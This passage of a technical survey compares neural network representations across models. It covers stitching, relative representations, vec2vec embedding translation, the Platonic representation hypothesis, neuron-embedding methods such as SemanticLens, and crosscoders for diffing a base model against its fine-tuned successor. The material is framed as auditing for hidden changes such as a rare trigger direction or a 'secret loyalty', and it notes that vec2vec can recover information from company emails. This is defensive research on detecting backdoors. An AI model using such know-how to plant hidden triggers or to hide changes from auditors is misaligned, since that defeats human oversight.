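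Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can give high accuracy even when the two networks have learned different things. They trained one image classifier on plain coloured backgrounds and another on greyscale digits. They then fed the colour network's activations for plain backgrounds into the digit network through a stitch trained to produce the class assigned to each colour. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, although the pictures contained no digits. They also replaced the first network with random vectors, grouped into one cluster per class, and stitched these into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest points, 97% at the third and 100% at all later points. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

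Smith and colleagues suggest that the stitches worked mainly because the incoming vectors formed well-separated clusters, which a linear layer can move to wherever the receiving network can use them. When they made the clusters noisier, accuracy fell. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a good map.

These results are mostly evidence against stitches trained on labels. A stitch trained by direct matching would not map a plain red background to the digit network's vector for a handwritten 3, because the digit network does not compute that vector for a red background. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching is too strict because it penalises errors in directions that later layers ignore. It proposes training the stitch to reproduce the receiving network's activations from the stitching point up to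 its second-to-last layer.

Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two models are functionally similar only if good stitches exist in both directions. If one network represents animals and flying while another represents only animals, a map from the first to the second can discard flying, but no map from the second to the first can restore it.

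### Moving features between language models

Stitching can carry individual features across language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps in both directions between a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used direct matching on general internet text, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

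| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small stitched into large | Large stitched into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to the originals and take them as support for a weak form of universality. The GPT-2 results fit this interpretation fairly well. For Gemma, stitching the small model into the large one raised the large model's loss by 0.92, so the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct token fell to about 40% of its usual value. In every pair, the large model did no better on translated activations than the small model did by itself.

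To transfer a sparse autoencoder, they translated the large model's activations down, applied the small model's autoencoder and translated the result back up. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant, these steps are equivalent to a new autoencoder for the large model, whose decoder vectors are the small model's multiplied by the upward matrix. The transferred autoencoder worked better than a random dictionary but clearly worse than one trained on the large model. One reason is that it can only detect and write directions within a subspace that has no more dimensions than the small model's activations. As a starting point for further training, though, it saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy on the Pythia pair.

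Steering vectors for changing the language of a response transferred unevenly between the two Gemma models. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one computed in the receiving model, while for others it hardly worked. Transferred vectors tended to work better for more common languages. Steering towards general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic features transferred between the GPT-2 pair. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. This is a concern for audits, because a concept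 that matters for safety, such as a secret loyalty, would usually be semantic and may be rare in the text used to fit the map. The experiments did not include a base model and its fine-tuned successor.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

A researcher can also avoid fitting a map by describing each input in terms of other inputs. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. The researcher picks a set of anchor inputs $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and replaces an input's activation vector $e_x$ with its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors:

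$$r_x=\big(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x,e_{a_m})\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a model's activations preserves the angles between them, so $r_x$ stays the same. In the toy networks, we can use "dog" and "aeroplane" as anchors and add the word "hen", for an animal that flies a little.

| Word | Activations in A | Activations in B | Relative representation in both |
|---|---|---|---|
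| sparrow | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| hen | (1, 0.5) | (0.35, 1.06) | (0.89, 0.45) |

The two networks' descriptions now match without any fitting. The descriptions lose some information, since (1, 1) and (2, 2) get the same one, and "stone", at (0, 0), has no angle to anything. Adding a constant to all activations would also change the angles, so the researcher should centre the activations first.

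Moschella and colleagues tried this on about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was about 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 when each word was described relative to 300 random anchors. In another test, they trained a classifier to rate English product reviews from a language model's relative representations, then applied it to a separate Spanish model's relative representations of Spanish reviews, using translated reviews as anchors. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy, was 83 on the Spanish reviews, compared with 90 on English ones. With ordinary activations, the Spanish score was 44. For Japanese reviews, relative representations gave a score of only 66.

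The choice of anchors limits what the method can detect in a fine-tuned model. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction at right angles to the vectors of all the anchors. If an input's vector had length 10 and gains a component of length 1 in the new direction, the only change is that its similarities to the anchors all shrink by a factor of 0.995. To make the new direction stand out, the anchors would have to include an input that activates it, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have such an input.

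### Translation without paired inputs

The methods described so far need some inputs that are known to correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that does not need them. It translates text embeddings, the single vectors that specialised models produce to summarise whole passages, from one model to another. The researchers gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, but no access to the texts or to the first model.

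The method uses small networks to map embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. Training rewards translations that other networks, called discriminators, cannot distinguish from genuine embeddings of the target model. It also requires that translating an embedding to the other model's space and back recovers the original, and that translation preserves the dot products between embeddings. For one pair of models, the full method matched 91% of texts correctly, and removing any one of the translation constraints tested reduced this to 0%.

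These constraints do not always determine the translation. If the four words in the toy example are equally common, swapping the two axes in network A leaves its set of points unchanged. A translator could therefore map "dog" to B's vector for "aeroplane" and "aeroplane" to B's vector for "dog", and still satisfy every constraint. Translation without pairs can succeed only because real collections of text are less symmetrical than this example.

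Jha and colleagues tested whether each translated embedding was closer to the correct target embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Between models built on different pretrained networks, this was true for 82% to 100% of ordinary texts. Selected results show that average cosine similarity is a poor guide to success.

| Translation | Test texts | Average cosine | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
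| Granite to GTR, vec2vec | questions and Wikipedia | 0.80 | 99% |
| GTR to E5, vec2vec | questions and Wikipedia | 0.83 | 84% |
| GTR to E5, vec2vec | medical records | 0.82 | 1% |
| Granite to GTE, optimal transport | questions and Wikipedia | 0.85 | 0% |
| GTE to E5, no translation | questions and Wikipedia | 0.68 | 100% |

Optimal transport, an older method that pairs up two known sets of vectors, reached a cosine of 0.85 with no correct matches, probably because GTE's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even a wrong match has a high cosine. The two GTR to E5 results are more worrying for an audit, because the map's average cosine was barely lower on medical records, yet it lost nearly all ability to distinguish one record from another.

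In practice, the method is mainly useful for attacks. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered some information about as many as 80% of a sample of company emails using only translated embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same kind of alignment. An auditor who can run both models doesn't need either method, because running any text through both produces a matched pair of embeddings.

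### Do all models converge on one representation?

Jha and colleagues present their results as evidence for a strong version of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed the original hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find them.

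They measured the similarity between two models by listing each input's k nearest neighbours in each model and calculating the share of the two lists that overlapped. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

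Part of the trend comes from model size. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with their calibrated scores, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge only on which items are nearest neighbours, not on the distances between them.

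Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the surviving agreement between vision and language models is coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may include almost anything with wheels. Among millions, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model might find captions about the same make of car. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 35% to 62% in the enlarged collections. The 0.8% is still hundreds of times more than chance, but identical representations would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size.

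They also found that recent language models no longer became more similar to vision models as they improved on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly held for two measures closer to predicting text.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the idea that only local structure converges. They linked all the inputs in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this global measure still rose with the models' ability. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the trend weakened. They weighted each link by

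$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.01, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37 and a 5% difference reduces it to less than 0.01. Their strictest setting was a hundred times smaller, which hardly any two separately trained networks could satisfy, so the weakening at moderate settings is the more telling result.

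Two philosophical replies question what any such score can show. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated, partly because the distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so models' representations cannot converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models cannot determine what their representations are about.

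The evidence indicates that very different models arrange inputs in roughly the same way, and that models trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely. This makes translation between language models plausible, but the purpose of an audit is to find fine and rare differences, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

### A base model and its successor

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the natural first guess for a map between the two models is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. Experiments by Jha and colleagues on GTE, Stella and E5, embedding models all built on BERT, suggest how well this might work. Comparing their embeddings directly, without any translation, identified the correct text among 8,192 in 99% to 100% of cases, although the average cosine similarity was only 0.38 to 0.68. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) similarly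 reports that small image classifiers that share the early part of their training could be stitched together with error rates close to the originals. But identifying the correct text is an easy test, since it requires only that most of each vector still lines up.

If the identity map leaves large errors, a researcher can fit a linear map W to reduce them, but W can then fit the change that the audit is meant to detect. Suppose fine-tuning triples the strength of a direction for "harmful request", so that the model refuses more often. The best linear map from the base model to the fine-tuned one multiplies that direction by three and leaves no error, so the researcher will find the change only by comparing W with the identity.

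A rare addition causes the opposite problem. Suppose the same base model has 100 uncorrelated directions of variance 1, and fine-tuning adds a direction that has strength 1 only on a trigger, which appears in one input in a thousand. A linear map from the fine-tuned model to the base model has no error, because it discards the new direction. A linear map from the base model to the fine-tuned model can't predict the addition, but it still explains 99.999% of the variance. Measuring the error on each input separately helps here, since the map is almost exactly right on ordinary inputs and wrong by about 1 on the trigger. But if fine-tuning also causes harmless drift that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the typical error on every input has a length of about 1, and the size of the error no longer distinguishes the trigger.

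An auditor who suspects a particular input of triggering a new behaviour can use stitching as a causal check. The auditor runs the base model's early layers on the input, translates the resulting activations and feeds them to the fine-tuned model's later layers. If the new behaviour disappears while the answers to ordinary inputs stay the same, it probably depended on something in the fine-tuned activations that the map could not produce from the base model's. If the behaviour remains, either the later layers cause it or the map has reproduced the activations that do.

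## Describing both models' neurons in a third model's embedding space

Another way to compare two models is to describe each neuron by the inputs that activate it most, then place these descriptions in the embedding space of a third model. A translation map, by contrast, connects whole layers without identifying the concepts in either. Because the third model supplies the common space, the two models can differ in size, design and coordinates. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, whose inputs are easy to inspect by eye.

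### From a neuron to a vector

The third model is often a version of CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar vectors, so a photograph of a dog gets a vector close to that of the words "a dog".

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) used this property to label neurons without a dataset hand-labeled for every concept. As *CoSy* (2024) describes the procedure, CLIP first scores how well each concept on a list fits each test image. The neuron then gets the concept whose scores best match its activations, especially on the images that activate it most.

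In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) give each neuron a position in the embedding space as well as a label. Their method, SemanticLens, has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on a dataset and keep the images that activate the neuron most. Such a neuron usually has a value at many positions in the picture, so the researcher averages over positions.
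2. Crop each image to the part that activated the neuron. A technique called concept relevance propagation (CRP) works backwards from the neuron and gives every pixel a share of the credit. The crop leaves out regions whose share is below 1% of the largest.
3. Feed the crops to the third model, which turns each into a vector.
4. Average the vectors.

If $E_k$ is the set of crops for neuron k and F is the third model, the neuron's vector is

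$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}F(x)$$

Averaging weakens the influence of backgrounds, which vary from one picture to the next. In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 crops were enough for the average to settle. Cropping helps distinguish neurons whose activations over whole images look alike. For example, a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes are active on the same photographs of faces, but their crops show different parts of the face.

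Neurons from any layer of any image model now lie in one space, which researchers can search with a word or a picture. When Dreyer and colleagues searched the classifier ResNet50v2 for "person", the two closest neurons responded to hijabs and to dark skin. Another search found neurons that responded to watermarks, which a classifier can learn to use as a shortcut. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in August 2025, according to the team's institute, Fraunhofer HHI (2025).

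### Checking the labels

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make 40 pictures of each concept on a list, then measured how strongly the pictures activated a neuron. A label scored 1 if its pictures activated the neuron more than those of any other concept on the list, and 0 if they activated it least. The table gives average scores over 200 neurons in the last feature layer of two classifiers. INVERT is an older method that needs hand-labelled images.

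| Classifier | Concept list | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| | Broden (parts, colours, textures) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| | Paco (object parts) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VGG13 | ImageNet classes | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| | Broden | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| | Paco | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

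All three methods clearly beat random labels, but none was best in every case. SemanticLens did best on object parts, perhaps because of the cropping. It did worse on VGG13 with the other two lists, possibly because that network's neurons are harder to interpret, so averaging their crops is less meaningful. Its average score across all the classifiers and lists ranged from 0.49 to 0.54, depending on which version of CLIP was the third model.

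### A similarity score with a direction

To compare model M with model N, Dreyer and colleagues find the closest neuron in N for each neuron in M, and average the cosine similarities:

$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|V_M|}\sum_{\vartheta\in V_M}\ \max_{\vartheta'\in V_N}\ \cos(\vartheta,\vartheta')$$

Here $V_M$ and $V_N$ are the two models' sets of neuron vectors. The score measures how much of what M represents also appears in N, so swapping the models can change it. Suppose an old model has one neuron for "dog" and one for "bird", and a new model has the same two plus one for "watermark". The watermark neuron's closest match in the old model has a similarity of only 0.2.

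| Direction | dog | bird | watermark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old to new | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| New to old | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.73 |

The old-to-new score shows that the new model has kept everything the old model learned, and the new-to-old score shows that it has also learned something new. The four similarity scores discussed earlier cannot distinguish losses from additions because each gives the same result in both directions.

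In a layer of realistic size, one neuron with no close counterpart in the other model barely lowers the average. ResNet50v2 has 2,048 neurons in its last feature layer, and if one of them had a best match of 0.2 and the rest matched perfectly, the average would be 0.9996. An auditor should therefore sort the neurons by their best match and look at the worst ones instead of relying on the average.

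Losses are harder to find than additions. Fine-tuning usually keeps the number of neurons fixed, so a neuron that starts detecting watermarks must have done something else before. But several neurons in M may have the same closest match in N. Dreyer and colleagues labelled 146 neurons in that layer of ResNet50v2 as "dog". If one of them switched to watermarks, the other 145 could still provide close matches, and the old-to-new score would hardly change.

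### Two versions of ResNet50

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers of the same design, ResNet50 and ResNet50v2. ResNet50 was trained for 90 passes through its data and ResNet50v2 for 600, and ResNet50v2 was more accurate. Both had neurons for birds. They differed most clearly on the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded, mop-like coat. ResNet50 had a neuron for mop-like texture and used it to recognise both Komondors and mops, whereas ResNet50v2 had a neuron specific to the dog. Another neuron in ResNet50 responded to a spotted texture and helped it to recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers.

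The mop and the burrito are selected examples, but counts of labelled neurons show the same pattern. ResNet50v2 had relatively more neurons for whole animals and fewer for parts of animals. This fits earlier findings that long training makes neurons more specific to single classes. However, the two models had different training recipes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of longer training.

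For the directional scores, the third model was DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Among four versions of ResNet50, the one trained for 90 rounds matched the others worst, and ResNet50v2 matched them best. More surprisingly, ResNet50's last feature layer was closer to that of VGG-16, which has a different design, than to that of the smaller ResNet34. No one knew the right answers beforehand, so these comparisons illustrate the method but don't test whether it finds a planted difference.

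### Following neurons through training

In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) had already placed neurons from several models in one space to watch concepts form. Their system, ConceptEvo, builds the space in three stages from a fully trained reference classifier and does not use CLIP.

The method first lists the ten images that most activate each neuron in the reference model. It then learns a vector for each neuron, so that neurons with images in common have vectors close together and random pairs have vectors far apart. Next, it gives each image a vector such that the average over a neuron's ten images lies near the neuron's vector. A neuron from another model, or from an earlier stage of training, then gets the average vector of the images that activate it most.

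To check the clusters, Park and colleagues showed 260 people groups of six neurons, with each neuron illustrated by nine image patches. Five neurons came from one cluster, and the sixth was a random neuron from outside it. Agreement between people's choices and the clusters was 0.90 when all the neurons came from one model and 0.86 when they came from different models and stages, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

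ConceptEvo was also tested on a classifier deliberately spoiled by training it with a learning rate five times too high. Between the 12th and 13th rounds of training, a measure of how widely the classifier's neurons were spread in the space fell from 1.48 to −1.80. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to backgrounds. ConceptEvo therefore detected a known fault, but the fault was drastic and also destroyed the model's accuracy.

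Relying on a reference model is awkward for an audit. ConceptEvo directly assigns a vector to an image only if the image is among the top ten for some neuron in the reference model. It has to estimate the other images' vectors from the neurons they activate in common. If the reference is the base model, the space will probably be least detailed where the fine-tuned model has learned something new.

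*Concept-Monitor* (2023) tracks neurons in a space based on CLIP-Dissect. As a classifier was fine-tuned to detect diabetic eye disease, its neurons moved closer together in this space. The neurons may have become more alike, or they may have come to detect differences between retinas that a general-purpose CLIP barely represents.

### What the descriptions leave out

That ambiguity affects every method of this kind, because two neurons can differ in the common space only if the third model gives their inputs different vectors. If fine-tuning taught a classifier to react to a faint pattern of pixels, CLIP might give pictures with and without the pattern almost the same vectors. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticLens depends on the third model's knowledge of the field and can inherit its biases. For skin cancer, they used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. An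 auditor who doesn't know what changed cannot choose a specialized model this way. *CoSy* raises the related objection that CLIP-Dissect's descriptions come from a model that is itself hard to interpret.

Using only the strongest activations loses more information. Suppose a neuron for dogs starts to respond to watermarks as well, and 3 of its 30 strongest crops now show watermarks. If dog and watermark vectors have a cosine of 0.2, and all the dog crops share one vector, the neuron's new average vector still has a cosine of 0.994 with the old one. The average does not change at all if the watermarks activate the neuron a little less than the 30 best dog crops do, or if the auditor's dataset contains no watermarks.

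The experiment on skin cancer suggests that this problem occurs in practice. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons in a classifier that responded to rulers, plasters and reddish skin, none of which should affect the diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer and then added these artefacts to clean test images. A red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. The model's sensitivity to the artefacts fell sharply only when they retrained it on images with artefacts added at random. Some of the remaining neurons probably responded to redness too weakly, or alongside too many other things, for their top images to show it.

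Top images can also give a feature the wrong meaning. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of describing features from sparse autoencoders trained on the image encoders of vision-language models. In one, they gave the vision-language model the five images that most activated a feature. In the other, they gave it a blank white image while steering the encoder with the feature, and the model described what it saw.

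The researchers examined 300 features on which the two methods differed most. For Google's Gemma 3, the descriptions based on steering identified 125 features as backgrounds, while those based on top images identified the same features as animals, presumably because animals often stood in front of those backgrounds. These top images were shown in full, with a heatmap marking the active region. When the researchers hid the inactive regions instead, the number fell to 23, which supports cropping the images, as SemanticLens does. Steering alone did worse than top images on most of the study's other measures, but combining the two gave the best descriptions.

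Ferrando and colleagues also searched Gemma 3's image encoder for features representing depth and perspective, which earlier work had considered unique to DINOv2, and found apparent examples of both. They call this evidence anecdotal, but it is a reason not to call a concept new just because one search of the older model failed to find it.

### The same concept in a new role

Even with a perfect description of what activates a neuron, we would not know how the model uses that activation. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The two patterns are similar in meaning, but a classifier that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

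Fine-tuning can change how a model uses a concept without changing any neuron's vector, so an audit that compares these vectors can miss the change. If fine-tuning alters only the later weights, so that the model now uses "watermark" as evidence for "ox", the neurons in an earlier layer still match perfectly, as they would with CKA.

SemanticLens includes a separate measurement that might reveal the change. CRP traces a prediction back to the neurons and gives each a relevance score for how much it contributed. For the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, the relevant neurons included ones for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which are common in the training photographs of oxen. Dreyer and colleagues confirmed that this was a real weakness by testing the model on generated pictures that contained no ox. When a picture had only one of the three, the strength of the model's "ox" output easily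 separated it from pictures of real oxen (above 0.98, where 1 is perfect separation). With all three together, separation fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures.

An auditor could compute these scores before and after fine-tuning and look for neurons whose vectors stayed in place while their relevance changed. Dreyer and colleagues did not try this plausible extension on a model known to have changed in this way.

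Park and colleagues did measure whether changes in neurons mattered for particular classes. For an image x, they multiplied the change in a neuron's activations between two stages of training, $\Delta Z(x)$, by the gradient of the class score $h$ at the earlier stage. A neuron's importance for a class is the share of that class's images for which the product is positive:

$$I=\frac{\#\{x:\ \nabla h(Z(x))\cdot\Delta Z(x)>0\}}{\#\{x\}}$$

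One neuron that changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands scored 0.92 for "bow tie", a class in which over 70% of the pictures show a person wearing one. The measure was tested by patching neurons' earlier activations into the later model. Reverting the most important quarter of the changes reduced accuracy most, while reverting the least important quarter sometimes increased it.

This is causal evidence that the changes affected the output, but the measure would miss the change in the watermark example. If only later weights change, $\Delta Z$ is zero for every neuron in the earlier layer, so each neuron's importance is also zero. The auditor would have to find the change in a later layer or compare relevance scores.

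### Language models

Dreyer and colleagues worked only with images and left text for future research. The nearest equivalent for language models is Concept Explorer, which Marcílio-Jr and Eler present in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026). They took 36,864 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on SmolLM2, a small language model, and collected the 16 passages that most activated each feature. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each set of passages, and a text embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, which users can explore as a map.

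Concept Explorer covers one model, but the same procedure could place two models' features on one map. The written descriptions could then also hide differences between the models. Several of the SmolLM2 features have nearly interchangeable descriptions, all about small symbols that mark menus, lists or headings. A new feature with a similar description would closely match one of these, whatever its function. Two separately trained dictionaries may also divide the same concept in different ways, a problem that jointly learned dictionaries are meant to reduce.

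## Learning one dictionary of features for several models

A researcher who trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each of two models then has to work out which features correspond, and many will have no good match. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that even autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn mostly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models at once.

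### One code, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder to connect either several layers of one model or several models. To compare models A and B, the researcher runs both on the same text and collects a pair of activation vectors, $x^A$ and $x^B$, for each token. The encoder combines the two vectors into one list of feature strengths:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W^A x^A+W^B x^B+b\big)$$

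ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

$$\hat{x}^m=b^m+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^m\qquad\text{for } m=A,B$$

Each feature therefore has one strength per token but two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The list of strengths is the common space. For the toy networks A and B, a crosscoder could learn an "animal" feature with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and a "flies" feature with decoder vectors (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71). On "sparrow", both features have strength 1, and the decoders return the correct activations, (1, 1) for A and (0, 1.41) for B.

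A crosscoder thus treats a feature as the same in two models if it is active on the same inputs, whatever its direction in each. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

Apart from the penalty on the right, this is the same as training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the two activation vectors joined end to end.

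### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

The penalty could instead use the length of the two decoder vectors concatenated into one, $\sqrt{\|d^A\|^2+\|d^B\|^2}$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this does not produce features exclusive to one model.

For example, suppose a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in B, and the feature is useless for reconstructing A. Giving it a decoder vector of length 0.1 in A raises the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only from 1 to about 1.005. The vector in A adds about 20 times as much to the sum as to the joint length, so penalizing the sum tends to shrink that vector to zero during training.

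The joint length also favors shared features. A feature with length 1 in both models adds 1.41 to the penalty, while two exclusive features of length 1 add 2. Under the sum, both arrangements add 2 if the features have the same strengths, so training can split one shared concept into two apparently exclusive features without increasing the penalty. Later work found many such false exclusive features.

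### Sorting the features

The relative decoder norm measures how strongly a feature writes into one model compared with the other:

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

If A is the base model and B the fine-tuned one, R is near 1 for features exclusive to the base model, near 0 for features exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and near 0.5 for shared features. Some papers put the other model in the numerator, which reverses the scale. Unless the activations of both models are first rescaled to a similar size, R partly reflects which model has larger activations.

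For shared features, the cosine between $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ shows whether the direction has changed. The invented features below illustrate the possible results.

| Feature | Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | R | Cosine | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | shared, aligned |
| harmful requests | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | shared, rotated |
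| apologies | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | between the groups |
| polite refusals | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 | – | exclusive to the fine-tuned model |
| unhelpful assistants | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | – | exclusive to the base model |

The boundaries between exclusive and shared features are conventions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive if R is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Kissane and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, count a feature as shared if R is between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.3, the decoder vector is 2.3 times as long in the fine-tuned model as in the base model, so a "shared" feature may have become much stronger. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits the boundaries to the distribution of the features, and divides the shared features by whether fine-tuning preserved, amplified, weakened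 or redirected them. With more than two models, a researcher can calculate each model's share of a feature's total decoder length, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does.

The cosine is meaningful only if the two models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its successor roughly do. In the toy networks, the "animal" feature has a cosine of 0.71, although both networks use it in exactly the same way.

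### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, less than 0.5% of the dictionary, and the two models shared nearly all the rest. This is consistent with the hope that fine-tuning changes little.

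Some of the exclusive features made sense. Several in the base model were active on human-assistant conversations different from those Claude was trained to have, including dialogues with a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

Almost all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors. But in a few thousand, the two vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. A rotated vector alone doesn't establish that the model uses a concept differently, because later layers can undo a rotation, as in network B. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in similar models that rotated features often responded to a single token in a specific context.

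Kissane and colleagues found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, and they trained it on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied why exclusive features are hard to interpret. In their models, these features were active about ten times as frequently as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model where it is used, at a penalty of 1 per model. An exclusive feature has a net benefit of 2, while a feature shared by two models has a net benefit of 4. When space is short, an exclusive feature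 has to be active more often to be worth including, which favors exclusive features that combine several concepts.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic activations with known features. When the crosscoder had 4,096 features to represent 450 real ones, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones. When it had 1,024 features for 700 real ones, exclusive features were more active than shared ones. Real language models probably have far more concepts than any dictionary can hold, so the second test is more realistic. The researchers reduced the problem by reserving some features for shared concepts, which is one of several later modifications to the crosscoder.

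The nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in Claude and its base model are also puzzling, since there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. The method does not always produce this symmetry, because in the synthetic tests the number of exclusive features on each side followed the true proportions. But when a concept was active on partly different inputs in the two synthetic models, the crosscoder represented it with exclusive features on both sides. Some of the exclusive features may therefore be old and new versions of one concept that fine-tuning altered slightly. An auditor who counted them separately would report one concept lost and another added, when fine-tuning had only changed the contexts in which a single concept was active.

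### Following a model through pretraining

Crosscoders can also compare snapshots of one model saved during training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots each of two open models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and measured a feature's strength at each snapshot by the length of its decoder vector for that snapshot.

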